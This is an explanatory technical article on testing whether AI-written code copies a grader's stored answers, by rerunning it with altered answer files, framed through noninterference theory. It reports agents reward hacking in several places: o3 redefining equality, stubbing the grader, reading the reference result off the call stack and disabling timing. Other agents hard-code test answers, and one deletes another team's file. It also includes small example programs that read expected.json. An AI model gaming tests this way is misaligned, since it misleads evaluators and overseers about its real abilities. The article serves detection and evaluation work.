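# Testing whether generated code depends on the answers: paired runs with altered answer files as a noninterference test

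## How generated code is graded, and how it can reach the answers

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and work on a task over many steps. Developers and outside testers often measure agents on programming tasks because a second program, the grader, can mark the results. The grader runs the agent's code and compares its output with stored answers. If the code can access those answers, it can earn a full score by copying them, and the score then doesn't show whether the agent could do the task. Testers can check whether the code depends on the stored answers by changing them and running the same code again. The method comes from computer security, where researchers use such paired runs to check whether a program leaks secrets.

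The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found some cheating in every one of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, July 2026). A model that cheats on a task can appear to have an ability it lacks.

### A small workspace

Take a task small enough to hold in the head. The agent has to write a function that takes a list of numbers and returns the running totals, so that 3, 1, 4 becomes 3, 4, 8. It works in a folder, the workspace, with four files:

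- `task.md`, the task description;
- `solution.py`, where the agent writes its code. The finished version that it hands in is the submission;
- `expected.json`, the answer file, a list of inputs with the output that the grader will accept for each;
- `grade.py`, the grader.

An "answer file" is any stored data that determines what the grader accepts, such as a set of hidden tests or the labels of a machine learning test set.

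Once the agent has handed in its submission, a grading run goes like this:

1. The grader opens the answer file and loads the cases into its own memory.
2. It imports `solution.py`. Python executes any code at the top level of that file at this moment, before the first test.
3. It calls the function with the first input, 3, 1, 4.
4. The function returns a list.
5. The grader compares the list with 3, 4, 8, notes a pass or a fail, and moves on to the next case.
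6. After the last case it prints the share of passes as the score.

None of these steps looks at how the function arrived at its list. A function that adds the numbers up gets full marks, and so does this one:

```python
import json

def running_totals(numbers):
    for case in json.load(open("expected.json")):
        if case["input"] == numbers:
            return case["output"]
```

Some graders use a trusted solution to compute the right answer during the grading run instead of storing outputs in advance. The answer then exists only in memory, but it serves the same purpose as the answer file, and a submission may still be able to reach it.

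### Where a submission can meet the answers

The simplest way for generated code to get the answers is from a readable file. The submission may open the file during grading, as the function above does. Or the agent may open it earlier, while writing the code, and paste in the values, so the submission no longer needs the file.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which agents can easily hard-code test cases in this way or edit the test files. Extra tests that the agents had never had access to did little to help catch hard-coded answers, because a language model that judged the agents' work was already very good at spotting the clear cases.

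Moving the file out of the workspace closes this route but leaves others open. After step 1, the answers are in the grader's own variables, and a submission running in the same process can look for them there. Freed memory also often keeps its old contents until something overwrites them, so a submission that requests an uninitialised block may receive one that still contains the reference result. The same can happen with GPU memory.

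Answers can also leak through version history, the record that a tool such as Git keeps of a project's past states. Deleting the answer file from the current state does not delete it from this record. If a task asks an agent to fix a real bug that someone in the project has already fixed, the record also contains that fix unless the people who set up the task cut the record off before the fix was made.

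The answers may also lie outside the workspace. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it was not supposed to have and would not have in a realistic setting. NIST reports that the testing company Scale AI caught models using a search tool to look up answers to benchmark questions. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, the website that hosted many of those benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. An agent may also be able to infer answers without finding them. The shortcuts that *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) left open to 13 frontier models included inferring answers from metadata near the task.

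### Copying answers and tampering with the grader

When a submission copies the answers, the grader still compares outputs correctly, but tampering corrupts the comparison itself. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a June 2025 article from a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes two cases of tampering by OpenAI's model o3. In one, o3 redefined the equality operator of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, so that any comparison between its output and the right answer came out as true. In the other, o3 replaced the grader's evaluation function with a stub that always reported success, then submitted a trivial program.

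*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) presents a benchmark built on this division. Its agents edit machine-learning code to raise a model's score on test data. The paper defines "evaluator tampering" as an agent changing how the score is calculated or reported, and "train/test leakage" as the training code reading test data or labels that it should never see. Each episode starts from a fresh copy of the workspace. The agent proposes edits, a runner applies them and executes the training and evaluation, and a log records which files the code opens. Detectors then check whether the evaluation script has changed, whether the training code accessed the test files, and whether the reported score differs from a reference score.

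With no protection, scripted tampering and leakage attacks both succeeded in all 120 episodes for each of two language models. Scoring with a clean copy of the evaluation code stopped only the tampering, and barring the training code from the test files stopped only the leakage. Using both measures brought the success rate to zero. When Atinafu and Cohen let agents work without a script, the agents tampered in half the episodes and never accessed the test data. That proportion has little bearing on current agents, because the language models were TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, both very weak by the standards of late 2026.

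Altering the stored answers tests for copying. It does not reveal a grader that reports success for every output, because that grader will do so whatever the answer file contains. A log of opened files cannot show whether the code used what it read, and it records nothing if the code took the answer from memory.

Most people in the field call both copying and tampering "reward hacking". *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for behaviours that score highly without solving the task in the intended way. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and a numerical reward for each attempt shapes its later behaviour. METR notes that, strictly speaking, a model under evaluation receives no reward. Its cheating there is evidence of what it learned to do in training.

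The term "reward hacking" also covers failed attempts. In one of METR's tasks, agents often assumed that the workspace held the answers to a set of contest problems and wrote code to read them, but there were no such answers. METR counted these runs as reward hacking, with some hesitation. A paired-run test would correctly find no dependence on the answers, since a program cannot depend on answers that do not exist.

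### The kernel that searched the call stack

The best-known submission that took its answer from the grader's memory also came from o3. METR asked the model to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). The kernel had to compute prefix sums, the running totals in the example above. The grader compared the kernel's output with a correct result and timed the kernel.

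When one Python function calls another, Python keeps the caller's local variables on the call stack until the second function returns, and running code can inspect them. In this task, the grader had already worked out the correct result before it called o3's function, so the result was stored in a variable further up the stack. The function first searched for that result and, if it found it, returned it without computing anything. o3 marked that line in the code as a "shortcut path".

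o3 interfered with the clock as well. A GPU works on its own while the main program carries on, so a timer has to wait for the GPU to finish before it stops. o3's code disabled this waiting as soon as the grader imported it. The submission therefore appeared to produce a correct result in almost no time. METR later asked o3 ten times whether the plan was in line with what the user wanted, and ten times o3 answered no.

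Suppose someone had altered the correct result, say by adding 1 to the last total, after the grader computed it but before the grader called o3's function. If its search still recognised the altered numbers, o3's function would have returned them, and the grader would have compared them with themselves and recorded a pass. A real kernel would have returned the true totals and failed. Returning the planted error would reveal the copying, because no computation on the input would produce that error.

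Deleting the correct result would have revealed much less than altering it. According to o3's comment in the code, the function runs a real GPU kernel when it finds no reference result, so it would presumably have returned the right totals and appeared legitimate. Neither change would have exposed the disabled timer, because that tampering works the same way for any output.

METR found its cases by reading through runs with suspiciously high scores and, on tasks where a score could not exceed 1, by having another model read the transcripts. When METR tried both methods on one set of runs by an older Claude model, both caught the same two cases of cheating, the check on high scores caught one more, and the model reading transcripts caught two others. Cheating is easiest to spot in a transcript when the agent explains what it is doing, but MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes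 Thaman's finding that only 72% of reward hacking episodes include an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning. Comparing two runs requires neither a suspicious score nor an explanation from the agent.

### How often current agents cheat

o3 is an old model by now, and the strongest current ones cheat rarely on at least one broad test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon stood at 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%. For other models on the same test, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and also for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8%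 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins are wide. For Opus 5.5 the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

These rates cover more than copying, because Gray Swan's test also counts an agent that reaches its goal by crossing a boundary. Faisal gives an example that involves no answer file, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Comparing the new figures with METR's for o3 also can't show a trend, because the tasks differ and cheating rates depend heavily on the task. METR detected o3 cheating in 0.7% of runs across one collection of tasks, close to Astra's figure, but on one task from another collection o3 ended up cheating in every run. METR tentatively attributes the difference to the model being able to see the whole scoring function in the second collection, though those tasks may also have been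 harder.

A low average therefore does not show that any particular program is independent of the answers. The paired-run test checks one program at a time. It runs the same submission with the true answers and again with altered ones, keeping everything else the same. If the behaviour changes by more than it does between two identical runs, the submission depends on the answers. Computer scientists say a program satisfies noninterference if changing the hidden data never changes its visible behaviour.

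## Noninterference, and why one run cannot show a violation

In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined noninterference for computers that several people share. One group of users does not interfere with another if its commands have no effect on what the other group can see. For any sequence of commands, the second group must see the same output whether the machine runs the whole sequence or runs it with the first group's commands deleted. For example, if the first group can create, change and delete a file that did not exist at the start, the machine must always report to the second group that the file does not exist, even after the first group has created it.

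This version assumes that the machine holds nothing sensitive at the start and that secrets enter only through commands, as Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference* state. A grading workspace breaks the first assumption because the answer file is there from the beginning. The usual definition for a single program therefore varies the value of a secret input instead of deleting commands.

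Let P be a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same inputs. Let x be its public input and k its secret input. P satisfies noninterference if

P(x, k) = P(x, k′) for all x, k and k′.

In other words, x alone determines the output. P interferes if there is even one x and one pair of secrets for which the outputs differ. (Programs with random behaviour need another definition, such as the generalized noninterference that Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues (2023), in *Automata-Based Software Model Checking of Hyperproperties*, check for in software.)

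### Four small programs

In grading, P is the submission, x is the task input, k is the answer file, and the output is what the submission returns. The file `expected.json` from the running-totals task contains test inputs as well as expected outputs. The grader gives the inputs to the submission, so they are public and only the expected outputs belong to k. Everything else that could affect the result, such as the Python version or the system clock, counts as part of x and must stay the same across runs.

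In computer security, the worry is that someone will learn a secret by watching the public output. Here, the tester already knows the answers, and they are "secret" only in the sense that the submission is supposed to work without using them.

In this definition, the output is the list the submission returns, not its score. As with METR's kernel, a submission that copies the stored answer still passes when that answer changes, while an honest one fails, so comparing scores would give the reverse of the correct result.

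Of the four programs below, `stored` looks up the expected output in the answer file, `case_count` returns the number of tests in that file, and `totals` actually adds up the numbers.

```python
def copy(numbers):
    return stored(numbers)

def branch(numbers):
    t = totals(numbers)
    if stored(numbers)[0] == 0:
        return [0] + t[:-1]
    return t

def discard(numbers):
    stored(numbers)
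    return totals(numbers)

def count(numbers):
    print("one of", case_count(), "cases")
    return totals(numbers)
```

The second program uses the file to find out which of two conventions the grader wants. Running totals can include the current number (3, 4, 8) or only the numbers before it (0, 3, 4). With the input 3, 1, 4 and a file of five cases, the programs behave like this:

| Program | True answers | Last number now 9 | First number now 0 | A sixth case added | Interferes? |
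|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `copy` | 3, 4, 8 | 3, 4, 9 | 0, 4, 8 | 3, 4, 8 | Yes |
| `branch` | 3, 4, 8 | 3, 4, 8 | 0, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 8 | Yes |
| `discard` | 3, 4, 8 | 3, 4, 8 | 3, 4, 8 | 3, 4, 8 | No |
| `count` | 3, 4, 8, "one of 5 cases" | no change | no change | 3, 4, 8, "one of 6 cases" | Yes, if printed text is output |

`branch` computes everything it returns and uses the file only to choose which result to return. Searching its output for a planted wrong answer would therefore find nothing, even though the program violates noninterference.

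`discard` opens the file on every call but does not interfere as long as the file is always present. It crashes if the tester deletes the file, so it does interfere if a missing file is one of the possible values of k and a crash counts as output. A complete definition therefore has to specify which answer files it covers and what counts as output.

### Why a single run is not enough

Suppose a tester sees only one run, in which the input was 3, 1, 4, the answer file contained 3, 4, 8, and the submission returned 3, 4, 8. All four programs return that list, so the tester cannot tell them apart from this run. A more sophisticated rule for judging single runs would not help.

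No rule can test for noninterference by allowing or forbidding each run based only on that run's input, answer file and output. Such a rule would have to allow every run of a program that satisfies noninterference and forbid at least one run of any program that violates it. When the file contains 3, 4, 9, `copy` returns 3, 4, 9. A program that ignores the file and always returns 3, 4, 9 would produce the same run. That program satisfies noninterference, so the rule has to allow the run. The same goes for every other run of `copy`, since some constant program would produce it. The rule would therefore allow every run of `copy`, even though `copy` violates noninterference.

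In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) give the general theory. They call the record of one run a trace, and they model a system as the set T of all its traces. An ordinary requirement, or trace property, is a set of acceptable traces, and a system meets it if every trace in T belongs to that set. For example, "the system may not write to the network after reading from a file" is a trace property because each run can be checked on its own. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by its set of traces, and a system meets it if T is one of those sets. Noninterference is a hyperproperty because whether one run is acceptable depends on which other runs the program could produce.

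Rushby (2001), in *Security Requirements Specifications*, had made the same point under the slogan "security is not a property!" Rushby traced the difficulty to the fact that such requirements are counterfactual. Information flows from A to B if B would see something different without A, which is a claim about a run that did not happen. Counterfactuals also cause a practical problem, because removing one thing often forces other changes, and those may cause the difference. For instance, if an answer file contains a checksum of its own contents and a tester alters an answer without updating the checksum, a submission might crash because of the mismatch.

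### Refuting and proving

Two runs of `copy`, one returning 3, 4, 8 and the other 3, 4, 9, are enough to refute noninterference permanently. In Clarkson and Schneider's theory, a safety property forbids some "bad thing" that an observer can detect in finite time and that no later event can undo. For hyperproperties, the bad thing is a finite set of partial runs instead of a single one. In the same theory, a requirement is k-safety if its bad thing never involves more than k runs, where k is a number unrelated to the secret k above. For deterministic programs that always finish, noninterference is 2-safety.

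Many hyperproperties are harder to refute. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into k shares and outputs one share at a time. It may take k runs to refute the requirement that the system never output all the shares. No finite number of slow runs can refute a limit on the average response time over all runs, because there could always be enough fast runs to bring the average down.

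Passing pairs, however, cannot prove noninterference. `branch` passes when the tester changes the last number, and it would pass thousands of other alterations as long as none of them turned the first number into 0. Lists can be of any length, so the tester can never try every answer file. For any finite set of files the tester does try, someone could write a submission that computes the totals for exactly those files and copies the stored answer from any other.

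If the number of possible answer files and inputs is finite, a tester could prove noninterference by trying them all, but the number of runs grows quickly. With three totals that each lie between 0 and 99, there are a million possible answers to a single input. The tester would need one run per answer for each input, comparing every output with the first to check that they are all the same.

Proving noninterference for all cases requires reasoning about the code. One method, self-composition, joins a program to a copy of itself with every variable renamed. The prover shows that if both copies start with the same public input, they finish with the same public output, whatever the secrets were. This turns a question about pairs of runs into a question about single runs of a bigger program. Clarkson and Schneider prove that k copies do the same for any k-safety requirement. The proof for `discard`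 is short because both copies return `totals(numbers)`, and `totals` never uses the file. The paired-run test executes the same combined program, but for one choice of inputs at a time.

### Reading an answer and using it

A log of opened files can't establish noninterference because it doesn't show whether the answers influenced the program's output. `discard` accesses the answers, but they don't affect its output. METR's kernel copied its answer without opening a file.

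A tester could ban all access to the answer file and check the log of a single run for violations. If the submission has no other route to the answers, the ban guarantees noninterference, but it also rejects `discard`. Rushby calls such rules "shadows" of the real requirement. A computer system can only enforce rules about the run so far, so it has to enforce a stricter rule than its owners want.

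Researchers disagree about whether reading test files is cheating in itself. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight frontier models nine programming problems with faulty checkers or test data. Some agents also had an escalation channel, a tool for reporting a problem to a person instead of working around it. The channel and a written policy against reward hacking together cut the hacking rate from 23.6% of runs to 5.3%.

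Those figures count a run as hacking if the agent hard-coded an answer or changed a test file, but not if it only read the test files. That makes sense here because the instructions told agents to check their work against the visible test cases. But the written policy forbids reading checker scripts to work out the least that would pass. The language model that judged the finished code also had instructions to treat any submission that itself opens the test files as hacking, which would include `discard`. The three rules are more or less compatible. An agent may read the tests while it works, but not to work out the least that would pass, and its submission may not read them at all. The restriction on purpose is hard to apply because neither a file log nor a paired run can measure why an agent read the tests.

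Gomez also counted every edit to a test file as hacking, whatever its effect. Without the channel or the policy, 35 of the 85 hacks were such edits, and in 30 of those the submitted solution was correct. Excluding these harmless edits would reduce the 85 hacks to 55, and the 19 hacks that remained under the combined measures to 13. The measures would still look effective, but both counts would be about a third lower.

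*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research report on a small coding agent, labels a suspicious behaviour "present" if the agent did it, and also "effective" if it could plausibly have changed the score. The agent repairs bugs that the developers of real projects have already fixed. Reading the developers' fix through a hidden channel is a violation only if the submitted patch reflects that fix. Obtaining hidden tests is a violation even if the agent doesn't use them: "Acquisition is the violation; use determines effectiveness." The agent may read the tests that come with the project and the project's older history.

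Kim and colleagues had good reason not to treat every suspicious action as cheating. Their automatic search for suspicious commands and edits flagged 546 of 2,499 runs, but closer review confirmed only 31 of those as hacking. Most of the rest were ordinary work, such as looking through old commits to find when a bug first appeared.

It is hard to judge influence from a single run. In one case, the agent was repairing Django, a web framework. It downloaded the real fix from GitHub and submitted a patch with the same code. The report's appendix lists this as a confirmed effective case, although the main text gives the rate of effective hacks as zero. The resemblance is strong evidence of influence, but the fix only puts an existing loop under a new condition, and the agent had already found an older commit on the same subject, so it might have written the same lines without the download. Kim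 and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe effectiveness as "a possibility judgment, not a causal estimate".

A causal estimate would require running the agent again with a different fix at that address and checking whether the patch changed with it. Agents vary a lot from run to run, so one such comparison would be weak evidence. Testing the finished submission avoids this variation because the code stays the same, but it only detects use of the answers while the code runs. If the agent pasted the answers into the code earlier, the submission still satisfies noninterference.

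An access rule works well for files that nobody has a good reason to open, such as hidden tests, because one log entry is enough to show a violation. When reading a file is a normal part of the work, as with visible tests, an access rule mostly catches innocent behaviour, so it is better to measure whether the file influenced the code.

### Permitted dependence

Some dependence on a secret is harmless or even necessary. A login program has to respond differently to a right and a wrong password, so it can't satisfy noninterference as defined above. Declassification solves this by letting a named part of the secret affect the output. Goguen and Meseguer already listed "downgrading", the release of information to people with a lower clearance, among the policies their approach could express.

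Write d(k) for the permitted part of the secret. The condition becomes

P(x, k) = P(x, k′) for all x, k and k′ with d(k) = d(k′).

If d(k) is the number of tests in the answer file, `count` now satisfies the condition, because two files with the same number of tests make it print the same line. `copy` and `branch` still fail. The altered file must therefore have the same number of tests as the original. Otherwise, `count` would produce a difference that the rules allow.

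If a submission is allowed to depend on a piece of information, it can use that information in any way, including bad ones. For example, it could recognise the hidden tests by their number and switch to a slower, more careful method only for them. It would then do better under grading than in ordinary use without violating the relaxed condition. So d should contain as little as possible.

Whether information may reach the submission can also depend on its route. In Gomez's experiment, the agent could see 70% of the test cases, and the other 30% stayed hidden for the final check. The agent may use what it learns from the visible answers to write the submission, but the submission must not read those answers directly. Rushby discusses policies of this form, where A's information may reach C only through B, and calls them "surprisingly difficult to specify correctly". In the grading case, a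 rule that only blocks the direct route would let the agent paste the visible answers into its code, so the rule also needs to restrict what the agent passes on.

### Programs that hang, and running time

The definition so far assumes that P always finishes. But a submission could compute the totals, compare them with the stored answer, and loop forever if they differ. It would return 3, 4, 8 with the true file and nothing with an altered one.

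Whether this submission interferes depends on whether failing to finish counts as output. A termination-insensitive definition requires two runs to agree only if both finish, so the submission passes. Clarkson and Schneider point out that such definitions let a system leak information through whether it stops. A termination-sensitive definition also requires that either both runs finish or neither does, so the submission fails.

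The stricter definition suits the testing of submissions better, but a pair of runs can no longer show with certainty that a program violates it. Nobody can observe in finite time that a program will never stop. In practice the tester sets a time limit and counts a timeout as a result, so a program too slow to finish in time looks the same as one that hangs.

Running time can count as output too. The condition then also requires T(x, k) = T(x, k′), where T(x, k) is the time the program takes. Running time should count in METR's kernel task, because the grader measured speed. Two identical runs rarely take exactly the same time, so the tester has to count executed instructions instead or allow some tolerance.

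If running time counts as part of the output, `discard` also interferes under a strict definition. It returns the same list for every answer file, but it takes longer to read a longer file.

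## The test step by step, with a worked case

The test needs at least three runs: one with the true answers, a repeat run with nothing changed, and an altered run. For the running-totals task, the tester does the following:

1. Copy `solution.py`, record its hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes), and use this copy in every run.
2. Fix everything the submission can observe apart from the expected outputs, such as the Python version, the test inputs and their order, the random seeds, the clock and the network. Save the state of the machine as a snapshot.
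3. Start a new process from the snapshot, run the submission under the real grader with the true `expected.json`, and record what it does.
4. Restore the snapshot and run the submission again with nothing changed. This is the repeat run.
5. Restore the snapshot and change the expected outputs in `expected.json`, leaving the inputs as they are.
6. Run the submission and record the same things as before. This is the altered run.
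7. Compare the first run with the repeat run, and then with the altered run.
8. If only the altered run differs, find out how the changed answers reached the output.

`copy` returns 3, 4, 8 in the first two runs and 3, 4, 9 in the altered run, so it depends on the file. If the first run and the repeat run differ, the output varies even when the file stays the same, and one altered run can't show whether it depends on the file. The test has to use the real grader because a submission like METR's kernel looks for the answer in the grader's memory, and it would find nothing there in a simplified harness.

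Testers can easily neglect the copy and the hash in step 1. *GateTruth* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for hardware design, reports 56 results for which the software deleted the agent's design before the run finished, without keeping a copy or a hash. The agents' file-reading tool could also open the testbench, the code that checks a design. Nobody can now rerun those designs to see whether this access affected the results.

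### The same starting state for every run

State left over from the first run can hide a submission's dependence on the answers or make an independent submission appear to depend on them. Suppose `copy` saved its answer in a temporary folder the first time and returned the saved list from then on. The altered run would return 3, 4, 8 again, and the tester would see no difference. A submission that never reads the answers can also produce different outputs, for instance if it prints how many times it has run. The repeat run reveals the counter, because the output changes even though the answers don't, but it doesn't reveal the saved list, because all three runs agree. The tester therefore has to wipe everything the first run left behind.

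*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU kernels, times each kernel by running it many times in a loop, and some agents exploited this by writing kernels that kept state from one pass to the next. The harness now clears a 256 MB cache before every timed pass. It also shifts the data in memory each time, so that a kernel can't use a memory address to look up an earlier result.

A submission can also benefit from leftover data by accident. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, describes a bug in KernelBench, an older benchmark. The grader ran the reference solution just before the tested kernel, which then received the same block of memory for its output, with the correct values still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the result could therefore pass. Running the tested kernel first fixed the bug.

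Random number generators carry state too. If a generator's state carries over from one run to the next, the second run starts at a different point in the sequence. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) examines a benchmark that evaluated models on test data during training and used the same generators for training and evaluation. Testing more often could change the trained model, even though the evaluation used no labels. The remedy was to save the generators' states before each evaluation and restore them afterwards. One method that ran on a GPU still gave different results in identical reruns, which is the kind of variation a repeat run is meant to detect.

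*Knowledge as Code* (2026) gives every run the same start. To check whether an AI agent's earlier results still hold, it replays each command twice in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network, a read-only file system, and temporary and cache folders that start empty and are deleted afterwards. If the sandbox itself makes a replay fail, for example by blocking a write to a read-only folder, the result doesn't count. A tester of submissions needs the same rule, since a crash caused by a missing permission has nothing to do with the answers.

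Some of the settings to keep the same in both runs are less obvious than files. *Sandman* (2026), a sandbox service for training agents, checks eight of them before it grades: outbound network access, two CPU settings, the memory limit, the user account, the time limit, the time zone and the hash seed. The hash seed can change the order in which Python goes through a set of words, so an honest program that prints such a set may give different output in two runs if the seed differs.

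Even batching can change a model's outputs. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) tests whether language models reveal planted strings. When its control models processed prompts one at a time instead of in batches, 22,159 of 65,536 outputs changed, about a third. A complete repeat with the same inputs, order and devices reproduced every output exactly.

### What to record

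The most important thing to record is the submission's return value, with every digit. The record should also include the exit status and any crash or timeout.

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) probes AI-written code for security flaws in a format that would suit paired runs. Each probe fixes its inputs and uses neither randomness nor the clock. It records the input, the return value or error, and any side effects. It also intercepts attempts to use the network or start another program and records their full arguments. A tester of submissions needs those arguments because a program could return totals it computed itself while sending the stored answer to an outside server. Each probe lists its own setup failures separately so that they aren't mistaken for the code's behaviour.

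For files written, the tester compares both the list of files and their contents, which is safer to do from outside the sandbox. In the training system that *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes, the agent can rewrite almost any file in its sandbox, including the tools that a check would use. A server outside the sandbox therefore fetches a list of important files with their change times and compares it with an earlier list. The operating system records a file's change time separately from its modification time, and the agent can reset only the modification time. In a paired test, change times will differ between runs anyway, so they only help to find the files that the submission touched.

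System calls are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file. They help the tester find out how an answer reached the output, but a difference in calls between the two runs is weak evidence that it did, because of programs like `discard`. If the altered answers make the program take a different path, the two lists of calls also stop lining up, and the tester has to match corresponding calls before comparing them.

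Time needs many measurements. *FreeSBee* (2026) is about compiling cryptographic code so that its running time doesn't reveal secrets. It times a decryption program repeatedly on one fixed input and on random inputs, then compares the two sets of times with Welch's t-test:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average time in each set, s² is the variance and n is the number of measurements. A t-value above 4.5 counts as evidence that the times differ. The tester would apply this to a submission by timing it with the true answer file and with altered ones.

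### Tracing a difference

A tester can know that two runs differ without knowing why. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025) reports this problem in cryptographic software, where statistical tests could detect a leak but not locate its source.

The tester can narrow down the cause by altering fewer answers. If changing 500 answers changes the output, the tester changes only half of them, keeps whichever half still has an effect, and repeats. When a single answer is responsible, nine rounds are enough to find it, because 2⁹ is 512. The tester can also compare what happens inside the two runs. *Differential Slicing*, by Johnson, Caballero and colleagues, describes an automated method for security analysts that takes two differing runs of the same program and produces a graph of the causal differences between them.

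### Why to compare outputs and not scores

Scores are misleading when the grader marks against the altered file. An honest program that gets 80% of a set of yes-or-no labels right will drop to 20% if the tester flips every label, while a program that copies the labels will still score 100%.

Scoring every run against the original labels avoids this reversal, but it can still hide changes. If ten right answers become wrong and ten wrong ones become right, the score stays the same.

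The vendor report *Gate AI* (2026) tests for leaked information by shuffling the true labels and scoring a model's existing predictions against them, without running the model again. But any fixed list of predictions will usually score near chance against shuffled labels, even a list copied from the answer file. The report's AUC of 0.51 (guessing would give 0.5) therefore doesn't support its conclusion that the predictions don't rely on leaked information about individual cases.

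The ordinary permutation test is sounder, but it tests for something else. *PRAISE* (2026), a workflow for scientists who reimplement published AI models, recommends it when results look too good. The scientist shuffles the training labels, retrains the model and checks whether performance drops to chance. If it stays well above chance, information is leaking or the procedure contains an error. A clean model's performance should drop because shuffling scrambles the labels it was supposed to learn from. A paired run instead changes answers that the submission was never supposed to use, so a clean submission's output should stay exactly the same.

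### The lookup program in ProbabilityBench

In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) altered the answer file for programs that an AI agent had written. Their benchmark has simulated cases about peer review, hidden messages from an AI system, and credit risk. Each credit case is a short memo about a company, and the program has to predict whether the company will default on its debts within a year. The memos leave out some of what determines the outcome, so even the best possible predictor is sometimes wrong.

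The agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, received 50 training memos with their outcomes and wrote a Python function that returns a probability. In half of the trials it also received a file, `test.json`, with the 500 test memos and their outcomes. The prompt told it to maximise accuracy on those exact cases. This was close to an invitation to cheat, so the results don't measure how often agents cheat unprompted.

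Three subjects, three difficulty levels, three data samples and two conditions gave 54 programs. Dai and colleagues ran each finished program unchanged in a separate process that received only the text of the memos, though a program could still open its own copy of `test.json`. They stored the scoring labels elsewhere. All 54 programs gave the same predictions when rerun and when the memos arrived in shuffled or reversed order. One program failed its file-removal check, and the researchers kept that failure in their results.

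The lookup program comes from the easiest version of the credit task. When it loads, it opens `test.json`, hashes each memo and stores a probability of 0.99 for companies that defaulted and 0.01 for the others. To make a prediction, it hashes the memo and looks up the stored probability. If it can't find the memo, it falls back on a rule that gives points for warning signs such as weak cash generation or debts that fall due soon. The rule returns 0.8 for six or more points out of ten, and 0.2 otherwise. A probability above one half counts as a prediction of default.

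| State of `test.json` | Decisions changed | Accuracy against the original labels |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | none | 100% |
| Deleted | 81 of 500 | 83.8% |
| All labels flipped | 500 of 500 | 0% |

The program took all 500 answers from the file, but deleting the file changed only 81 decisions. With the file present, the program returns the true label for each case. Without it, the program returns the fallback rule's decision. Deletion therefore changes a decision only where the fallback rule is wrong. The rule was wrong in 81 cases and right in the other 419, an accuracy of 83.8%, so deletion left those 419 decisions unchanged even though the program had taken them from the file. Flipping the labels replaces each one with its opposite, so every decision that comes from the file has to change.

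The number of decisions that deletion changes thus depends on how accurate the fallback rule is. About 21% of the simulated companies default, so if the fallback always predicted "no default", deletion would change only about 105 decisions. The best possible predictor would be right on about 97.5% of these memos. With that as the fallback, deletion would have changed only about a dozen decisions, although the program would still have copied all 500 answers.

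Comparing the raw probabilities would have shown the full dependence even after deletion. The stored answers are all 0.99 or 0.01, and the fallback returns only 0.8 or 0.2, so all 500 probabilities must change. But this works only because the program happens to use different values for the two. If the fallback had also returned 0.99 and 0.01, the raw probabilities would have changed in only the same 81 cases.

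Each run also needs a new process because the program reads `test.json` only once, when it loads. If a tester flipped the labels while the program was running, the program would keep using the old labels, and no prediction would change.

Given the uncertainty in these memos, even the best possible predictor would get all 500 right less than once in 200,000 attempts. The perfect score alone is therefore strong evidence that the answers got in somehow, and the altered runs show that this program reads them while it runs. Another program with a perfect score had corrections for particular test cases written into its code, and neither deleting the answer file nor flipping the answers in it changed any of that program's predictions.

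### Checking a pipeline instead of a suspect program

The same kind of test can check whether an evaluation leaks its own labels. *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration* (Grynets, Fedorchuk and Lyashkevych, 2026) presents LRFB, a benchmark that measures how well language models judge descriptions of database code. It has 494 pairs of code and description, and 380 of the descriptions contain a planted defect. The judges must not see the labels, but the original record names revealed them. Names of correct records contained a marker for "clean", and names of defective records contained the exact defect type. The pipeline now sends no record names to the judges.

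Grynets and colleagues also added two automatic tests. The sentinel test puts a unique string in every label field and checks that none of these strings appear in the requests to the judges, the logs or the judges' outputs. The label-permutation test rewrites all the labels and checks that the requests and outputs stay the same, byte for byte.

The label-permutation test is a paired-run test with the labels as the secret. As with `branch`, it can catch leaks that a search for planted values would miss, such as a warning the pipeline adds to the request when a record has a defect. Such a search can also fail when it relies on a language model to repeat the planted strings. In *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026), models never repeated the strings, whether or not they could see them, but a comparison using altered text distinguished the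 two conditions.

Requiring identical requests is much easier than requiring identical outputs. Even with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero, each of the three judges gave inconsistent verdicts on 2 to 6 of 247 records over three identical runs. Comparing outputs byte for byte therefore requires holding the models' replies fixed, for example by replaying recorded ones.

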